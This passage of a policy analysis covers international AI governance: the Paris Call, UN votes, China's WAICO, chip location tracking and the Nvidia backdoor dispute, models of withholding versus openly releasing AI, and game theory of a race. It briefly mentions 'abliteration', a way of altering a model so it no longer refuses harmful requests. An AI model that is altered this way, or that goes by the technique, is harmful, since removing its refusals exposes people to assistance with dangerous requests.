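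A third group of governments has tried to agree on more. On November 9, 2026, nine of them signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promise to build in ways to shut their models down, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also want a common testing framework and a rapid alert system. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak.

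The United States, China and Chinese companies did not sign. A missing signature is weak evidence of refusal, since a government may not have been asked to sign. But American companies did sign, accepting commitments that their own government had not endorsed, so the US government's absence is probably weak evidence of what American developers would accept.

### How developing countries have voted

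The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI, all of them recommendations. In March 2024 it adopted an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build and use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's text, and both passed without a vote. That December the Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on military AI, with Russia and North Korea against.

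Agreement has weakened as the UN's own role has grown. In August 2025 the General Assembly, again without a vote, created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue that later met in Geneva. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The committee vote on the UN's role in November 2026 was much closer.

Governments at the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi avoided the problem by committing to very little. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It is mostly about spreading access to AI, and its proposals are voluntary. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A year earlier, in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a summit declaration that China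 and India accepted.

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Four days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump had said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call for coordination and China's long support for a central UN role suggest that Beijing would be more receptive than Washington, at least until the oversight applied to Chinese laboratories.

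None of these votes required developing countries to give up much. Almost none of them trains frontier models, so a rule for frontier developers would bind others. They give up more when they buy chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, obtained advanced chips only after its leading AI company removed its Huawei equipment, and India joined an American supply-chain group. When the reward was large enough, both governments accepted conditions that Washington had written, whatever they thought of its motives.

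### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own organization. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, summarizes the agreement and lists the members. A Council of member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the headquarters will stay in Shanghai.

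The organization's main tasks are training people in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Its aims also include safe and trustworthy AI. But according to SESEC, the agreement does not limit what members may build, require them to test their models, or let anyone inspect their laboratories. Its membership is therefore evidence that governments want technology and a voice, but it provides little evidence about which restrictions they would accept.

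Sixteen of the 37 members are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and every member of the European Union stayed out. So did Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference where China launched the organization, but Thailand is not a member.

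States can join WAICO without choosing a side, and a government that wants both Chinese training and British test results has no reason to give up either. Kenya belongs to WAICO and also to the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States. Indonesia and Kenya both signed the 2024 Seoul statement on severe risks, which China did not sign.

Some members want computing power. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the launch for broader access to advanced models and computing for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors. If the other members took up that idea, WAICO could become a place where countries bargain over who gets chips. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all members, are among the five countries for which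 Washington introduced new chip licenses in November.

WAICO is open to a similar charge of exclusion. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and thinks WAICO's members could adopt Chinese standards because few have the expertise to write their own. Countries that resent following American rules might then have to follow Chinese rules instead.

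### From incident alerts to chip tracking

Governments have treated the main kinds of AI restriction very differently.

| Restriction | China | United States | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Agreed to a channel with Washington | Agreed to a channel with Beijing | Little involved so far; Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call |
| Human control | Agreed for nuclear weapons in 2024 and, by the American account, for major military action in 2026 | The same | Strong support in UN votes |
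| Testing | Tests at home; outside the Western testing groups | Tests at home; expects to exchange methods with China | Several signed the Seoul statement |
| Limits on open-weight models | Encourages open release, but may restrict foreign access | Dropped its control on some model weights | Many want more open models |
| Caps on computing power | Opposes American limits on its supply | Limits others, with no cap at home | Objected to quotas under the tier rule |
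| Chip tracking | Questioned Nvidia over suspected tracking | Lawmakers want it for exported chips | No common position |

States are less willing to accept the measures toward the bottom of the table. These measures require a greater sacrifice, because a developer that accepts a cap on computing power gives up part of what it needs to compete. They also depend more on trust, because someone has to count the chips or look inside the data center. A government that cared only about its own advantage would resist these measures, and so would one that feared containment, so we cannot determine from this pattern alone how much the suspicion matters.

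Chinese AI laboratories already run many of the same safety tests as American ones, and the two governments have discussed exchanging methods, but they have not agreed that a bad result should stop a release. Until they do, joint testing is a form of research that a country can accept without accepting any restriction.

### The Nvidia summons

Chip tracking is the clearest case of one government's verification looking like spying to another. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Washington had just allowed back onto the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a system. The regulator announced no evidence that the H20 had one. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown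 technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and later argued that a remote "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers.

In May 2025, lawmakers did introduce a Senate bill, the Chip Security Act, that would have required exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring the idea. Both were meant to stop chip smuggling.

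Location checks don't have to reveal what a chip is doing. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometers there and back, and the chip is within 200 kilometers. It could be in southern Malaysia, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply, but they can't speed it up enough to make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore.

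A Chinese buyer still has reason to worry. The program that answers the server runs on a chip designed by an American company, which can change the program through updates. The buyer cannot easily check whether the program does more than report a delay, such as reporting what the chip is computing or waiting for an order to shut down. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The report showed that Washington was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer, although the trackers were not backdoors in the chips.

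Beijing also had a commercial reason for the summons, because a security scare about the H20 helped it steer Chinese companies toward domestic chips. The episode is good evidence that China will describe tracking as surveillance, but the commercial motive makes it weaker evidence that Chinese officials believed the H20 was compromised.

Americans make similar accusations. A few days before an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by People's Daily Online, contrasted the order with Microsoft's decision to offer DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers. Each government distrusts the other's technology in its own offices, and an agreement that relied on either country's hardware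 to police the other would immediately face the same distrust.

A better design would let both sides examine the tracking device. Engineers from the two countries could agree on a simple, separate unit that measures only location, publish its plans, and let each side open units chosen at random. Inspectors from several governments settled the Yinhe dispute by opening the containers together, without having to trust one another's intelligence. Chips are harder to inspect than containers because a hidden circuit is much smaller than a drum of chemicals. The United States would also have to accept the units in its own data centers, or the tracking would remain a condition of sale rather than a shared safeguard.

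### Releasing models openly instead of restricting them

Many developing countries and Chinese companies would prefer instead to respond to dangerous AI by giving everyone the model, so that defenders have it too. At the WAICO launch, Guterres praised China's open-source releases and called openness essential to access, according to Caixin Global. WAICO's tasks also include building open-source projects together.

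Withholding a model helps only if it delays the right people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines this with a mathematical model. When a developer keeps a system private, other people look for a substitute. They might steal it, distill it or use a foreign model. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, so the probability that group *i* has a substitute by time *t* is

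P(T_i ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λ_i t)

where λ_i measures how fast the group finds substitutes and 1/λ_i is its average wait. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the people who maintain small software projects. The attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and the defenders about 1.43.

After one year, about 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute anyway. An open release would give the model to the other 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders, so it would help defenders more. But a third group, opportunists, would never have found a substitute by themselves. For them λ is close to zero, so nearly all of their access would come from the release. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better. Restriction is better under some plausible values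 and release under others, and the baseline rates are assumed rather than measured.

The same model covers a compromise in which selected defenders get the system first and everyone else gets it later. The head start works only if the defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and the release comes after a time τ, the probability of success is

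μ / (μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

where λ_S is the attackers' rate. Suppose an average repair takes three months, so that μ is 4 a year, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A three-month window then succeeds about 57 percent of the time, and a six-month window about 74 percent. Lengthening the window helps, but attackers are searching throughout it, so even an endless one would succeed only about 81 percent of the time.

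The formula also helps explain India's complaint about Claude Mythos. A head start protects the organizations that receive it, but an Indian bank outside the group starts its repairs later, and until then it is no safer from attackers who already have a substitute for the model. A developer could answer much of the objection by including more defenders from poorer countries in the group, without publishing the model.

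Even governments that trusted Washington completely would be reluctant to restrict open models, because the models are free and useful. The Paris Call, for example, acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but it seeks to keep the benefits of open-weight development and sets no limit on release. The case for a narrow limit is strongest for models that could help opportunists do irreversible harm, such as starting an epidemic, because an extra six months may not be enough for defenders.

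### Suspicion or plain interest

A small example from game theory shows how suspicion and interest can each prevent a deal. Suppose two countries must decide whether to slow their AI development. Each values the outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

- both slow down: 4
- it races alone: 3
- both race: 2
- it slows down alone: 0

Let *p* be the probability one country assigns to the other really slowing down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Both countries want both to slow down, but a government that thinks there is an even chance of being cheated will race, so suspicion alone prevents the agreement. Inspections that raised *p* to 80 percent would make slowing down the better choice.

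If racing alone is instead worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down for every possible *p*. Trust no longer helps, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other would slow down. Only a penalty or a reward could make slowing down in each country's interest.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether that is right depends largely on what a government thinks would happen to a country that raced alone. If its leaders fear losing control of the system, racing alone has little appeal. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits much better with the view that a country racing alone would come out ahead.

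The charge that AI safety warnings are a pretext could do the most harm to agreement on restrictions. A government that thinks the danger is invented will see only benefits in racing ahead while others stop, and inspections cannot give it a reason to stop too. The double-standard and exclusion charges are less damaging, because a government that makes them still wants the danger reduced and objects only to the terms, which negotiators can change. Beijing and developing countries mostly make these two charges, so their suspicion should be easier to address than disbelief in the danger would be.

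The United States opposes AI restrictions even though it does not fear that others are using AI safety to contain it. It has rejected global AI governance, voted against the UN's scientific panel, and placed no cap on its developers' computing power. It leads in AI and would have the most to lose from a limit. China might likewise refuse many of the same restrictions even if Washington lifted the chip controls tomorrow.

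The chip controls may make China less willing to join an agreement to limit frontier AI. A survey experiment could test this. Researchers would ask Chinese officials or citizens whether China should join such an agreement, after reminding a randomly chosen half of them about the chip controls. Any large difference between the two groups' answers would be the effect of the reminder. Everyone surveyed would probably already know about the controls, so the experiment would tend to understate their influence.

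Polls about AI in general cannot show whether Americans would support a deal with China to slow it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) supports its case for a slowdown with an Associated Press-NORC survey, which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still oppose a deal with China, or support one only if the chip controls stayed.

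China has kept making agreements while the controls were in force, but all of these agreements required little of it. This suggests that the controls have a limited effect on China's willingness to make undemanding commitments. They could have a large effect on its willingness to accept a more demanding one, such as opening data centers to inspectors, which neither government has yet asked of the other.

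### Reciprocal limits

Critics who complain of a double standard want limits that bind everyone. Amodei's plan would slow American companies first but keep the chip controls, so it only partly meets that demand. A fully reciprocal limit might bar companies in both the United States and China from training a model above a certain size until outside evaluators have tested the previous one. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

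The same limit on computing power would affect the United States and China differently, because the United States has several times as much of it. A cap just above what the largest American laboratory uses now would not restrain anyone in China for a while, and American critics would say it favored China. If both countries had to cut their computing power by a tenth, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese critics would call the rule containment. Limits tied to dangerous abilities avoid part of this dispute, because whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen does not depend on who trained it.

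*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. The two governments would agree in advance on which events should trigger a slowdown. This is more practical than bargaining after an incident, when each side would suspect the other of exaggerating or hiding what happened. Enforcement would be difficult because neither country would let the other switch off its data centers. In practice, each would have to apply the brake to its own companies and let the other check that it had done so.

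The trade threat that Salib recommends could enforce compliance. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5, a country that expects the other to comply and would lose 3 points if caught cheating should comply as long as it thinks the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. But the threat works only if Washington would also lift restrictions when China complied, because a country that expects the same controls either way gains nothing by slowing down. China could impose penalties too, by restricting rare earth exports.

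### Shared evaluation

Joint testing requires less of everyone, and Bessent has already said he expects the two governments to exchange methods. They could begin with open-weight models, which both can download. If an American and a Chinese laboratory ran the same tests on the same model and got the same results, either government would find it hard to dismiss them as propaganda. If the results differed, the engineers would at least have a specific discrepancy to debate.

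Neither side could share everything, because a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid is partly a guide to attacking one. A third country that both governments trusted could run the sensitive tests and publish only the scores. For the other tests, the Paris Call's signatories plan a public collection of results and testing tools in a standard format. That would also help countries such as Sierra Leone, which cannot afford their own testing programs but need to know whether a model is safe to use in their hospitals.

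Shared evaluation addresses the pretext charge much more than the other two, because it can show that a danger is real but does not give anyone chips or a vote. A government that had seen the results might reasonably insist more strongly on both.

### Access in return for restraint

The third remedy is to offer technology in exchange for restraint, as the nuclear treaty promised. Developing countries can't offer to stop training frontier models, but they can secure their data centers, stop buyers from passing on chips, and report incidents. In return, they could get a guaranteed supply of chips and early access to models that find software flaws. Cambodia's request for computing power and India's for reliable access suggest that some countries would accept such a deal.

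Washington gave India an assurance about access after the June 2026 cutoff, but this guarantee is weak because it does not bind the next administration. A written agreement would be a stronger guarantee if it specified the grounds for suspending access, required notice, and let the buyer appeal to someone other than the seller. These terms would not stop Washington from acting in an emergency, but they would require it to explain its decision.

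A similar deal with China would be much harder. American officials think the chips would help the Chinese army, and no promise about AI safety would remove that concern. Also, if China accepted limits, received a million chips and then broke the agreement, Washington could stop further sales but could not take back the chips already sold. It could disable them only if they had the remote shutdown that Beijing suspects they have.

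Rented computing would fit such a deal better, because the owner of a data center can cut off a customer at any time and watch for very large training runs. China might object that its companies would depend on foreigners who could see their work. A data center in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, would be one way to share control. For now, though, Washington's November rule restricts this kind of rental. Chinese demand may also be weak. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while the country builds up its own chip industry, and as that industry improves, the United States has less to offer in exchange for restraint.
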